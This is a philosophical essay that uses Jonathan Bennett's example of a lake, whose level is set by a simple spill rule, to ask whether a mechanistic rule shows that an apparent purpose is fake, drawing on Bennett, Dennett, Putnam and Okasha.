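# The lake that preserves its wildlife: when a simple mechanism shows that an apparent purpose is not a real one

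## The lake case and the two ways of describing it

Teleology explains things by the ends they serve, as when we say that a mole digs to find worms or a gardener digs to plant beans. Aristotle and his followers applied such explanations to all of nature, including stones, which they said fall because they seek their place at the centre of the Earth. The founders of modern philosophy rejected these explanations. Descartes held that purposes are of no use in physics, Francis Bacon called the search for them sterile, and Hobbes mocked the idea that stones would rather be lower down. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, collects these verdicts and calls the death of teleology the received view.

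Biologists never quite gave up the vocabulary of goals. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" to biology for a kind of goal-directedness that would be objective and scientifically useful, and would not imply that evolution follows a plan. It is still disputed whether statements about goals are literally true, and the subtitle of *Goal attributions in biology* lists three possible answers: "objective fact, anthropomorphic bias, or valuable heuristic?"

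The dispute is sharpest over systems that seem to pursue an end but have no identifiable part that could pursue it. A lake's level, for example, stays fairly steady through wet and dry weeks, and the fish, frogs and wading birds in and around it survive. One can say that the lake acts to preserve its wildlife, but a short rule linking inflow to outflow describes the same behaviour. Does the rule show that the lake never had a purpose? If so, what more would a system need before we could correctly say it has one?

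The lake case assumes that nobody built the lake. If engineers had set the height of its outlet for the sake of the birds, the purpose would be the engineers' own. Kodaj calls this kind of purpose extrinsic. His example is a god who arranges mechanical systems to serve divine ends. He sets this example aside because the disputed kind of teleology would have to belong to the nature of the thing itself. The same restriction applies to the lake.

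### A lake that spills over a sill

The rule is short enough to write down. The figures here are purely illustrative and describe no real lake.

Let the lake have a surface area A of 1 square kilometre and a single outlet, a natural sill of rock over which the water spills. Write h for the height of the water above the sill, in metres, and q for the inflow, in cubic metres per second. The outflow is k·h, with k equal to 2 m²/s, so each metre of water above the sill sends 2 cubic metres a second downstream. (Over a real sill the flow rises somewhat faster than in proportion to the height. The straight line keeps the arithmetic easy and makes no difference to the philosophy.) Whatever comes in and does not go out raises the level, which gives

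A·dh/dt = q − k·h.

The level stops changing when the two flows balance, at h = q/k. An inflow of 1 m³/s gives a steady level of 0.5 m, and an inflow of 2 m³/s gives 1 m. The level is regulated only by the flow over the sill, which increases as the water rises. Nothing in the lake measures the level or compares it with a target.

If the inflow holds constant and the lake starts at some other level h₀, the gap closes exponentially:

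h(t) = q/k + (h₀ − q/k)·e^(−kt/A).

The time scale A/k is 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days. After that time, 37 per cent of the gap remains, and after seventeen days about 5 per cent. Suppose a storm adds 300,000 cubic metres to the lake in an afternoon when the level is 0.5 m. The level rises to 0.8 m, falls to 0.61 m within six days, and after seventeen days is a centimetre or two above where it began.

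Suppose the lake's animals need a water level between 0.3 m and 1.2 m, because the spawning shallows dry out below that range and the nests flood above it. They are then safe at any steady inflow from 0.6 to 2.4 m³/s, a fourfold range. Brief extremes are less harmful than sustained ones because the lake responds slowly. A flood of 3 m³/s that lasts two days raises the level from 0.5 m to only 0.79 m. If the flood continues, the level passes 1.2 m after about seven days, flooding the nests, and eventually settles at 1.5 m as reliably as it did at 0.5 m.

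The lake's steady level therefore depends on the inflow, and over a certain range it happens to be one at which frogs and herons can live. The numbers 0.3 and 1.2 come from the animals' biology and appear nowhere in the equation, so someone has to compare them with the equation to find that the lake preserves anything.

### Goals, functions and explanations

What the last few paragraphs gave is a mechanistic description, that is, a description of behaviour by physical causes and intrinsic properties (area, height, the weight of water), with no mention of goals, evidence or benefit. An input-output rule is something slightly different. It is a generalisation that tells which output a system gives for each input, and one can have it without knowing the mechanism. A hydrologist with one gauge upstream and another downstream, and no view of the sill, could work out that the outflow is a weighted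 average of past inflow:

outflow at time t = (k/A)·∫ q(t − s)·e^(−ks/A) ds, taken over all past delays s.

Recent inflow counts most, and an inflow's weight falls to 37 per cent of its previous value with every 5.8 days of delay. The sill explains why this rule holds. Some input-output rules are not mechanistic. "Whenever the animals are in danger from the water level, the lake does something that helps" also links inputs to outputs, but it groups them by how they affect the animals, so nobody could apply it with flow gauges alone.

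A teleological attribution is a claim that something has a goal, or does what it does in order to bring about some result, such as "The lake spills more after rain in order to keep the nests dry." Two possible goals for the lake are easy to confuse: returning to its steady level and keeping the wildlife alive. The first seems more defensible because it doesn't depend on the wildlife. It also fits a common mark of goal-directed behaviour, described by Samengo (2017) in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*: many possible initial states end up in the pursued goal, as when a football that could start anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. If two copies of the lake have the same inflow but start at 0.4 m and 0.8 m, their levels differ by only about 2 millimetres after thirty days. Samengo adds that the information about where a system started must pass to something outside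 the agent. Here it passes to the river, which has carried away nearly all of the 400,000 cubic metres that separated the two lakes.

But a pendulum also passes this test. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which plainly has a goal, with a pendulum returning to rest, which plainly has none. Both tend towards some end state. An account that identifies goals by that tendency alone has to explain why the pendulum does not qualify, a difficulty Bedau calls the equilibrium problem. The lake seems to be the same kind of system as the pendulum, except that frogs live in it. Most people inclined to attribute a purpose to the lake are thinking of the frogs, so the second candidate, the survival of the wildlife, is the one that needs defending.

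The function of a part is what it contributes to something larger, and a thing can have a function without pursuing anything, as a heart valve does. In this sense, one might say that the sill's function is to hold water in the shallows. Biologists often define function by history, however. *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, by Allen and Bekoff, defines a trait's function as an effect that helped to preserve the trait through natural selection. By that standard, the sill has no function, even though the frogs benefit from it, because there was never a population of lakes in which those with badly placed sills died out.

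People can assign an end to something without supposing that the end explains it. Joo, Yousif and Knobe call this "mere teleology" and reserve "teleological explanation" for the thought that an object is actually explained by its end. Their first experiment used objects that were designed for one purpose and are now widely used for another. People can say what such an object is for without thinking that this use explains it. Similarly, villagers who drink from the lake may say that it is for drinking water without thinking that their thirst explains the sill. But people do move from assigning an end to treating it as an explanation. Kodaj cites work on the teaching of biology in which students instinctively took the function of a trait to be its cause.

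In *Cognitive ethology*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett builds on work by Charles Taylor from 1964 to give a condition that must hold if the survival of the wildlife is to explain what the lake does. The condition can be tested against the numbers. Let G be a result and A an act (not the lake's area). An animal has what Bennett calls an instrumental property when it is so placed and so built that, if it soon does A, it will reach G shortly afterwards. A teleological explanation applies only if, whenever an act would lead to G, the system reliably performs that act, provided it is physically able to. An animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing leads to eating, and will do something else when that leads to eating instead.

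After rain, the lake seems to meet the condition. When the level is 1.1 m and rising, a larger spill would help to keep the nests dry, and the lake does spill more. In a drought, it fails the condition. When the level is 0.35 m and the inflow has dropped to 0.4 m³/s, the animals would be safe if the lake let out no more than it received, but it lets out 0.7 m³/s and the water sinks towards 0.2 m. A defender of the lake can appeal to the proviso, because a sill cannot close and so holding water back is outside the lake's competence. That reply keeps the generalisation technically true, but it leaves little for the goal to explain, since the lake can then do only one thing, which is to spill water at a rate fixed by the level, whether the animals gain or lose by it.

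### The argument from the rule to the missing purpose

We can state the suspicion that the rule leaves no room for the purpose as an undercutting argument. It is an objection to inferring a goal from the observations of the lake, not to any of the observations themselves.

1. The lake behaves as though it acted to preserve its wildlife.
2. A single short rule linking inflow to outflow covers all of that behaviour, and physics explains why the rule holds without mentioning wildlife, goals or benefit.
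3. If a single mechanistic rule covers all of a system's behaviour, then no goal explains any of that behaviour.
4. A system has a goal only if the goal explains some of what the system does.
5. Therefore the lake does not have the goal of preserving its wildlife.

The first three steps are enough to show fake teleology in one sense, which is that a pattern looks goal-directed although no goal explains it. The stronger conclusion that the lake has no such goal also requires the fourth step.

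Premise 2 is true of the model by construction. A real lake also loses water to the air and the ground, and wind piles water up at one end, so its rule would need more clauses. How many clauses a rule can have and still count as one short rule is a real question, but a lake is not a very hard case.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which has to be limited to a single rule because a broader version would prove too much. Rabbits are physical too, and a complete enough physiology could in principle explain each of their movements without mentioning that foxes are dangerous. If the existence of any mechanism ruled out goals, neither rabbits nor people would have them. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, builds this restriction into his unity condition, which says that a goal is genuine only where it unifies behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. Others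 would not accept the premise even in this limited form. McShea and Babcock examine four dichotomies that they think have distorted the debate over teleology, and the first is the idea that teleological explanations are opposed to mechanistic ones. If there is no such opposition, a complete account of the sill does not settle whether the lake has a goal, and anyone who claims it has one must still explain what the goal adds.

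Bennett gives Premise 4 good support in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, where he calls the concept of a goal or purpose "essentially explanatory". The obvious objection appeals to the mere teleology of Joo and colleagues, in which one ascribes an end without claiming to explain anything. But this makes ends very easy to attribute. The lake would be for the frogs in the same way that it is for the villagers' drinking water, and by the same reasoning it would also be for the mosquitoes.

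The argument also does not settle what would be enough for a system to have a purpose. A system could be too complicated for a single rule, and so fall outside premise 3, but still have no goal. A landslide is presumably such a system. Some philosophers look for a further requirement in the system's organisation or history. A far stricter requirement would be a basic law of nature that itself refers to an end. According to Kodaj, John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan formulated such a law in 2006 for a centre-seeking rock, though actual rocks do not obey it.

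### What it means to call the purpose fake

People who agree that the lake's purpose is fake may still disagree about whether the statement "the lake has a purpose" is false, true but redundant, or only a manner of speaking.

Bennett argues, using a thermostat as his example, that when a single physical account matches the account in terms of goals, the physical one should prevail and the other "is false and should be rejected", however stimulating it may be. On this view, "the lake spills in order to preserve its wildlife" is false in the same way as a wrong figure for the lake's area. The undercutting argument depends on this reading, because its conclusion is that the goal is absent.

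The redundant reading has a longer history in the philosophy of science. Lecture notes on Larry Wright's paper *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism* describe how several empiricists tried to rescue teleological descriptions by showing that each was equivalent to some purely mechanistic description, which gave it a "respectable logical status". For the lake, the translation might be that for steady inflows between 0.6 and 2.4 m³/s, the level settles between 0.3 m and 1.2 m, and the animals survive at those levels. This is true, so if the teleological sentence means only this, it is true as well, and the translation cannot be used to show that it is false.

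It is doubtful that the translation succeeds. It needs the facts about the animals as well as the rule for the water, so the rule alone is not equivalent to the original sentence. It also drops the words "in order to". It includes the facts that the water settles at certain levels and that the animals live at those levels, but not whether the water settles there so that the animals can live, which was the point in dispute.

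On the remaining reading, "The lake looks after its birds" is a figure of speech that doesn't assert a goal, and the sensible question is whether it is useful. The choice between a bias and a valuable heuristic in *Goal attributions in biology* applies here. Bennett allows that ignorance can excuse talk of thoughts and wants, since we often lack the chemical explanation, but that excuse doesn't cover a lake we can explain with a one-line equation. Convenience might be an excuse. A warden who thinks of the lake as looking after its birds will correctly expect one wet afternoon to do the nests no harm, but will also expect the lake to keep its water in a dry summer and be wrong by the end of the first week.

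## The view that a single mechanism defeats the goal

The lake comes from Jonathan Bennett's book *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976). In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett recalls that he called its teleology fake because a simple mechanistic pattern covers everything the lake does for its wildlife. His test is how many physical rules it takes to cover the behaviour. If one rule is enough, there is no goal. An animal's hunting can have a real goal if it would take hundreds of rules, with nothing in common except that the movements they cover tend to bring the animal food. This holds even though each movement has a complete physical explanation.

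### Acting on information

During the drought, the lake failed to meet the condition of reliably doing whatever would lead to the goal G. No real animal meets this condition either. Bennett offers to produce a counterexample for any animal and any goal. For example, he could decide to give an animal food if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. From then on, this routine would get the animal food, but the animal does not perform it because it has not learned of his decision.

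The generalisation therefore has to be about information. If the animal has the information that some act would bring it G, it does that act, so long as it is physically able to. Bennett coined the word "registration" for having information in this sense. Belief is one kind of registration. It differs from simpler kinds in degree, and part of the difference, he thought, is whether the creature can learn from experience. He conceded in 1983 that he had probably not drawn the line correctly, but he did not much mind, because he cared more about the structure of registration as a whole. Nobody supposes that a lake believes anything, but the height of its water does carry information about recent rain, so we can ask whether a lake could register something.

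An animal can also register something false. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, imagines one that catches flies and sometimes takes in a windblown piece of bark of about the same size and shape. To allow for such mistakes, he introduces a "comparison set", which consists of the situations that resemble the present one to the animal's senses and in which it really can do something to get food. The animal counts as seeking food if its movement would probably get it food in those situations, even if it fails this time.

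This gives the lake's defender a better answer to the drought, when the water stood at 0.35 m and the lake let out more than it received. The water also stands at 0.35 m when the inflow is a steady 0.7 m³/s, and then the same outflow does the animals no harm. The two situations differ upstream, but everything acting on the sill is the same. So the defender can say that the lake made a mistake, as the fly-catcher did with the bark. Absurd as it sounds, the theory of registration by itself doesn't rule this out. Once we allow for error, a failure to reach the goal doesn't show that there was no goal, and Bennett needs another way to exclude the lake.

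### Why the mechanistic rule wins

Suppose two generalisations cover exactly the same events, but one mentions a goal and the other mentions only the system's intrinsic properties. Bennett holds that we should prefer the mechanistic one because it is more basic, its concepts apply more widely, and physical principles allow more precision. Height, weight and rate of flow apply to every lake, and to a bath with the tap running, while "keeping the nests dry" applies to few things. He suggests that we should perhaps prefer the mechanistic account even if it took two or three generalisations to cover what the goal covers in one.

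A deeper explanation usually doesn't make a shallower one false. The egg still cooked because the water was hot, even if we can also explain this in terms of molecules. To conclude that a redundant goal is absent, Bennett therefore needs his further premise that goals are essentially explanatory. If a mechanistic rule already explains everything, the goal has "no honest work to do". Heat remains explanatory because countless arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, so the word "hot" groups together cases that a molecule-by-molecule account would treat separately. Bennett requires a goal to group cases in the same way.

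He also came to think that the preference for lower-level accounts needed no special principle. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, reconsiders a rule he had accepted for years, that we should always choose the more economical explanation of an animal's behaviour. If two explanations predict different behaviour, he thinks we should find out which is right. If they predict the same behaviour, the one that credits the animal with more needs a reason for the extra complexity, as any theory would. There could be planets on which most vaguely goal-seeking behaviour really did involve thought, and it would be a bad habit there to expect the lower-level explanation to be true. Critics therefore can't put the argument that the lake has no goal down to a prejudice against crediting simple things with minds, since adding a goal to the rule for the spill yields no new predictions.

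In 1993 Bennett considered four answers to the question of why we should accept any goals at all if chemical explanations are always more basic than explanations by wants. One is that some human movements have no chemical explanation, which he says nobody believes any more. Another is that we don't know the chemistry, which would make goals a stopgap. A third is that no justification is needed and we may describe people and thermostats however we like. He finds this attitude in some of what Daniel Dennett wrote about the "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Bennett's own answer is that goals group together events that chemistry treats separately. When an animal looks for food by many methods and on many different clues, anyone who has seen the pattern can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow".

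A thought experiment in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* supports this answer. A predator threatens an animal. An observer who knows roughly what the animal thinks and wants can predict that it will do something to improve its chances, without knowing whether it will climb, swim or lie still. A physiologist with superhuman knowledge of its brain can predict every movement of its limbs. Bennett then supposes that the physiologist is slightly less than perfect. She can predict that the animal will go roughly towards a tree and make roughly climbing movements, but for all she can tell it may stop just short of the trunk or fail to hold on tightly enough. So she can't predict, as the first observer can, that the animal will do something likely to save it.

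A little ignorance does not damage predictions about the lake in this way. If a hydrologist knows only that the inflow is within 5 per cent of 2 m³/s, the steady level must be between 0.95 and 1.05 m, and the nests are dry throughout that range. Small errors about the physics therefore lead to only small errors about the wildlife, and assuming that the lake is concerned for its birds would not help anyone predict something the hydrologist has missed.

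### Four ways of grouping what goes in and what comes out

Under the unity condition, a system has a goal only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two requirements. First, a single account in terms of one kind of goal, G, must cover the whole class, so that on each occasion the system acted because it thought (or, for simpler systems, registered) that this was the way to get G. Second, no single mechanistic generalisation may cover the same class.

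For Bennett, a generalisation is mechanistic when it links one sensory kind to one motor kind. A sensory kind groups inputs by their intrinsic character, such as a certain smell or a dark patch of a certain size in the visual field. An evidential kind groups them by what they are evidence of. A rustle, a paw print and a glimpse of orange fur have little in common as stimuli, but each may be evidence of a tiger. A motor kind groups outputs by what the muscles do, so climbing, swimming and lying still belong to different motor kinds. They may all belong to one instrumental kind, because each tends to keep the animal alive when a tiger is about.

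Bennett's plainest example is an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of some chemical in the water. These movements may well bring it food, but we can predict when and how it will move without mentioning food, so he thinks they don't support the idea that it wants to eat.

The grouping has to follow the animal's senses and not ours. We might notice that an animal reacts whenever another one nearby is frightened, in all sorts of circumstances, and suppose that only the evidence of fear unites them. If frightened animals give off a characteristic smell, and our animal is detecting the smell, then its inputs belong to a single sensory kind after all. Bennett also lets a single kind have adjustable settings, so that inputs count as the same kind if they differ only in the values of a few parameters, and so do outputs. Without that allowance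 it would be absurdly easy to have a goal. Each height of the water would be a new input and each rate of spill a new output, and the lake would contain infinitely many mechanisms. (How to count mechanisms in less obvious cases is a problem of its own.)

For Bennett, variety in the inputs is enough. If an animal gives the same warning cry, with no significant variation, in response to dozens of different signs of a predator, he accepts this as evidence that it thinks a predator is near. He says this slightly modifies his 1976 position, and he credits the change to a criticism by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke (1981), in *Demonstrative thought and psychological explanation*. He dismisses the reverse case, where the same input leads to different actions, as magic. If the same smell led an animal to run on Monday, climb on Tuesday and dig on Wednesday, and each was the way to get food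 that day, nothing reaching the animal could account for its making the right choice.

It follows that a creature that has a goal and can recognise means to it must contain a great many mechanisms. Descartes had noticed something similar, but he concluded that a machine could never have enough mechanisms to act as we do in all the circumstances of life. He called reason a universal instrument, whereas a machine would need a particular arrangement of its organs for each particular action. Bennett agrees that separate mechanisms are needed but sees no reason why there could not be enough, especially given how small the working parts of a brain are. In his view, a thinking, wanting animal is a tight cluster of mechanisms that together make it register evidence about how to get something and then act on it.

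### The thermostat and the chameleon

A thermostat looks at first like a simple goal-seeker. It "wants" the room to be at 68 degrees, "thinks" that closing its switch will warm the room, and closes the switch. Bennett finds this comparison instructive, and much better than the philosopher Ned Block's comparison with a vending machine, because the thermostat at least shows a pattern of behavior that a goal could explain. Block's machine gives a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and Block likened the nickel state to a desire for a nickel. But the machine never does anything that it "thinks" will bring in a nickel, so it fails the first requirement.

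The thermostat also follows a short rule. Its switch closes whenever the switch's own temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. The rule mentions neither the room nor the goal of 68 degrees. If someone holds a lighted match to the thermostat in a freezing house, the switch opens. Someone who thinks the thermostat has a goal can say that it has a false belief about the room, so the match doesn't refute that goal, just as the drought didn't refute the lake's. But the rule also covers this case, without attributing any belief about the room to the thermostat. Both accounts fit the same events, and Bennett chooses between them by giving priority to the mechanistic one.

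The chameleon is a harder case, because most people would say that it flicks out its tongue in order to eat the fly. Bennett supposes we find that one uniform mechanism produces the flick. The fly's nearness triggers the tongue and its location sets the direction, so a few parameters of the fly's position govern a few of the tongue's movement. He thinks we might plausibly respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes this as evidence that our ordinary concept of a goal includes something like the unity condition.

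The reaction "that's all it was" is some evidence for this view, but it could have another source. A creature with only one mechanism for catching flies is also likely to be rigid. It may keep flicking at the same painted dot, and that rigidity alone might make us reluctant to say it has a goal. Since having a single mechanism and being rigid usually go together, it is hard to know which one we are reacting to.

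### The lake under the condition

The input to the outlet is the height of the water above the sill, h. The possible heights differ in only one parameter, so together they form one physical kind, the nearest thing a lake has to a sensory kind. The outputs are rates of flow over the same sill, which also differ in only one parameter. One rule, k·h, gives the flow at each height.

The occasions that most favour the goal are the wet days on which a larger spill helped to keep the nests dry. If we are generous about registration, we can bring them under a generalisation linking an evidential kind to an instrumental kind, namely that whenever there are signs of danger to the nests, the lake does something that reduces the danger. But the rule for the outflow also covers all of those days, as well as the dry days on which the spill did harm. This class of days therefore meets the first requirement,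 on a charitable reading, but fails the second.

The defence from error now fails as well. A day of drought resembles a safe day at the sill because the water stands at 0.35 m on both. This physical description is enough to tell us which situations belong in the comparison set, without the idea of keeping animals safe. But Bennett argues that when an animal finds food by many different clues, we need the idea of getting food to describe what its situations have in common, and no simpler idea could replace it.

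Returning to a steady level, the other goal one might give the lake, does no better, because the same rule covers every return.

Bennett treats this as a matter of degree. He rejects the goal when its pattern coincides with a single mechanistic one and accepts it readily when the pattern draws on thousands of mechanisms. For many cases in between, his verdict is "permissible but not very good". The scale depends on how complex the behaviour is, regardless of whether the thing is an animal or an artefact. A lake with one sill is at the bottom of the scale. If the rock had a second notch a metre up, so that the outflow rose more steeply once the water reached it, describing the outflow would take two rules, or one rule with a kink, and the lake would be only slightly higher on the scale.

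The idea of degrees fits somewhat awkwardly with the claim that the losing account is false, because "permissible but not very good" sounds like a verdict on a choice of words, whereas "false" is a verdict on a fact. Baldness may be a helpful comparison. It comes in degrees and some heads are hard to classify, but it is still false that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Bennett himself pointed out in 1993 that a thing can fall off the bottom of a scale.

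### Objections to the unity condition

Bennett reports that Donald Davidson, in "Rational Animals" (1982), took him to imply that a thing could lose its entitlement to thoughts and wants because somebody discovered a single mechanism underneath them. On that reading, a chameleon would want flies only until biologists discovered the mechanism behind its behavior. Bennett replies that this was a misunderstanding, because the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. If biologists found such a mechanism in the chameleon, they would learn that it had never had the goal.

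The reply seems right, but it means that anyone who attributes a goal is predicting what physiologists will find. Given how little we know about animals' central nervous systems, how could anyone be confident that no single mechanism controls the behaviour? Bennett thinks this confidence is easy to come by. An animal searching for food runs, climbs, digs, swims, bites and keeps still in response to various sights, smells and sounds. It uses many different muscles, and uses some of the same muscles in different ways. We can judge without examining its brain that no single mechanism is likely to explain all of this.

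Such a judgement can still turn out to be wrong. Bennett describes an animal that gives a certain cry in response to one kind of stimulus, and is then found to give it in response to dozens of other kinds. The pressure to find a single explanation grows with each new kind. The explanation may be that the animal has evidence of a predator each time. But an observer may instead discover a subtle smell or high-pitched sound that was present every time, in which case a simple stimulus-response rule explains the cries. The more varied the known stimuli are, the less likely it is that they share a hidden one, though nobody can rule it out.

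Peacocke objected that the condition gives the wrong answer about a creature with only one way of catching flies. The condition would make any explanation of the creature's behaviour by thoughts and wants "spurious", as Bennett quotes him. Bennett takes this as an appeal to intuition and asks what the creature is like. If one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, he has no inclination to say that thought guides the creature towards a goal, and he would think worse of his theory if it implied otherwise. If the creature makes the same movement in response to a wide variety of clues, it does look like a goal-seeker, but then it satisfies the condition.

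That is effective, if a little quick. A creature might catch flies by responding to one clue with one movement, but use quite different methods to get beetles, worms and fruit. Its fly-catching alone fails the condition, but its food-getting as a whole may pass, and the condition requires only that some class of behaviour pass. Bennett can therefore allow that the creature catches flies in order to eat, even if catching flies is not a separate goal. Anyone who shares Peacocke's intuition may well be picturing an animal of this sort.

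If the class of responses is drawn widely, however, the lake also appears to have a goal. A real lake protects its fish in other ways besides spilling. Ice floats and insulates the water beneath it. A large volume of water warms slowly in a heatwave. Where the rock supplies carbonates, they neutralise some of the acid in rain. No single mechanism covers the cold, the heat and the acid, but all these responses help the fish survive. If we may choose the class, we can leave out the winters when the ice lasts so long that the fish run short of oxygen. The remaining episodes are physically different and seem to be united only by a goal, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the lake is trying to keep its fish alive.

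Bennett could answer that nothing in the lake registers that any of this would help the fish, and he never claimed that meeting the unity condition was enough for having thoughts and wants. But he had believed that failing it was the only obstacle to attributing a goal to the lake, and when readers of the 1976 book objected, he came to agree with them. Bennett now says that the lake lacks, among other things, anything that would make a generalisation about its goal explanatory. The generalisation explains nothing if it is a coincidence that one system has so many mechanisms with the same helpful tendency. Seeing the ice protect the fish gives us no reason to expect the lake to protect them from the next threat, whereas an animal that has evolved or learned ten ways of hunting rabbits may well have an eleventh.

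## The view that a purpose can be a real pattern or an observer's projection

The last objection to the lake's having a purpose was that its record of protecting the fish doesn't help us predict what it will do next. Prediction is also central to the view of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a thing has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as an agent. On his view, finding a mechanism does not automatically rule out the goals. Projectivists also deny that the spill rule refutes the lake's purpose, but they do so because they think talk of a purpose reflects how a thing strikes an observer, so the lake never contained a purpose for the rule to refute.

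### Predicting a thing by treating it as an agent

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett describes the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do what would further its wants if its beliefs were true. He contrasts this with the physical stance, in which we predict from the thing's makeup and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume the thing will work as designed, as most of us do with alarm clocks. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense.

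The procedure seems to work too easily on anything that stays put, an objection Dennett raises himself with the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. We could predict that the lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett rules the lectern out because this story doesn't help us predict anything about it that we couldn't predict already.

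People are different, he argues, even for an observer who could predict their every movement from physics. He imagines Martians who can do this. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders shares, but they miss a real pattern, because they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

Dennett counts even a simple thermostat as a believer, at the bottom of the scale. It would work as well attached to a tank of water as it does in a room, so its "belief" is hardly about a room. As we add ways of sensing and heating the room, the device suits fewer other surroundings. Dennett sees no point in this series at which real beliefs suddenly appear. The lake is at the simple end of the series. Its sill would spill water in the same way from a flooded quarry with nothing living in it, so nothing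 about the sill connects the height of the water with birds.

"Real Patterns" (1991) gives a more exact account of what the Martians missed. A pattern exists in some data, Dennett says, if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has thought of it. We may reasonably accept a few errors in the description if that makes it much shorter, and two people may make this trade-off differently without either being wrong.

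His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells turn off or stay off. Small groups of cells called gliders travel diagonally across the grid, and anyone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without applying the rule to every cell. The grid can hold a computer that plays chess. We could predict its moves fairly well by asking what a good player would do, but working them out cell by cell would take an enormous amount of work.

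The chess player is compatible with the third premise of the argument against the lake, that a single mechanistic rule leaves a goal nothing to explain, even though one rule covers every event in the Game of Life, including the player's moves. That rule is about individual cells, while Bennett's condition is about the inputs and outputs of the whole system. For the chess player, these are positions on the chessboard and replies to them, and no short physical rule links them, whereas the lake's short rule is about the whole lake.

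Dennett accepted that a mechanical explanation can sometimes defeat the claim that a thing has a goal. Bennett quotes him as saying that confirmation of a "much too simple" mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account". Bennett thinks Dennett was relying here on something like the unity condition, without making it official doctrine. He would also like Dennett to give up the word "stance", because it suggests that we may look at things however we please, whereas Dennett thinks it is an objective matter whether a thing's behaviour shows the right pattern.

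Dennett also held that a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for, and an animal only because of what natural selection favoured in its ancestors. A natural lake has neither owners nor ancestors, so by this test too it would have no desires. Bennett is not persuaded, because people explained behaviour by beliefs and wants for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution.

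### What the purpose adds once we know the rule

To apply Dennett's test to the illustrative lake, suppose that the warden reads the level every hour to the nearest centimetre, and that it is always between 0 and 1.5 m. Each reading has 151 possible values, so recording one takes about 7.2 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Someone who knows only that the lake keeps its animals safe can rule out levels below 0.3 m and above 1.2 m, which leaves 91 values, or about 6.5 bits. Knowing the purpose therefore saves 0.7 bits a reading for as long as the animals are safe. By the standard of "Real Patterns", this is a real but faint pattern.

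Almost anything else we know about the lake saves more bits than knowing the purpose does. Outside a severe flood, the level changes by less than a centimetre in an hour, so the next reading can only be the same, one centimetre higher or one centimetre lower, which takes about 1.6 bits to record. If we have the spill rule, a starting level and a record of the inflow, we can calculate every later level, so knowing the purpose saves no more bits.

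Even the 0.7 bits come from the range of levels, so somebody who knew the range but had never thought of the lake as having a purpose would save just as much. To save more bits, the purpose would have to predict what the lake does when the animals are in new kinds of danger, and the drought has already shown what happens then. The purpose account never predicted much, so it would be odd to describe this as a much too simple mechanism disconfirming a rich account.

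The animals can still help us predict the water level. A visitor with no gauge who finds old nests close to the shore can infer that the level has seldom gone above 1.2 m, because birds that nest where it floods lose their eggs or move away. The visitor is using the nests as a gauge, like the stain on a harbour wall, and doesn't need to assume that the lake's purpose is to preserve the birds.

### Whether explanations at different levels compete

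A more general argument against letting the mechanistic rule settle the matter is that two explanations of the same thing can both be correct. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975). A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through a square hole an inch wide, but not through a round hole an inch across. In principle, a physicist could calculate the path of every particle in the peg and the board, and deduce that the peg will not go through the round hole. Putnam thought this a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it obscures the relevant facts, which are that the peg and board are rigid and that the peg is wider from corner to corner than the hole. Those facts hold whether the peg is wood or steel. Accepting the physicist's calculation is no reason to reject the geometric explanation. Similarly, the spill rule could be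 the whole truth about the water even if the lake is preserving its wildlife.

A common reply is that explanations do compete when they cover exactly the same events. The geometric explanation of the peg is not displaced because it also covers pegs made of other materials, including pegs that nobody has made yet. Bennett similarly defends explaining an animal's behavior by its goals, because goals group episodes that chemistry treats separately. The lake's apparent purpose doesn't group any events that the spill rule treats separately.

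This reply proves too much as it stands. The outflow from the lake equals k·h, and once the lake has run for a while, it also equals a weighted average of past inflow. These two descriptions of the same events are compatible. Accounts conflict only if they disagree about what the behaviour depends on. "The lake spills in order to keep the nests dry" implies that the spill somehow depends on what is good for the nests, whereas the rule implies that it depends only on the height of the water.

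We can test this by changing one thing at a time. If we replace the birds with a species that needs the water at 1.6 m, the lake spills exactly as before. If we lower the sill by half a metre, every steady level drops by half a metre, regardless of the effect on the spawning shallows. Putnam's geometric explanation does much better on the same test, because a steel peg sticks just as a wooden one does, but a peg with its corners shaved off goes through.

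Most lakes keep to levels that suit the animals living there, whether they lose water over rock, through gravel or over a beaver dam. A defender of the purpose might argue that this is the kind of higher-level pattern Putnam had in mind, since no single spill rule covers all of these lakes. The pattern is real, but it exists because animals stay and breed where the water suits them, which is also why the nests were a good gauge. The wildlife therefore varies from lake to lake to fit the levels, rather than the reverse.

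### Purposes as projections

The philosopher Samir Okasha compares three views of goals in *Goal attributions in biology*. Two are forms of projectivism, which treats goals as something observers read into nature rather than as objective facts. According to one, statements about goals come from a human bias and science should get rid of them. According to the other, they are literally untrue but worth keeping because they help people make discoveries.

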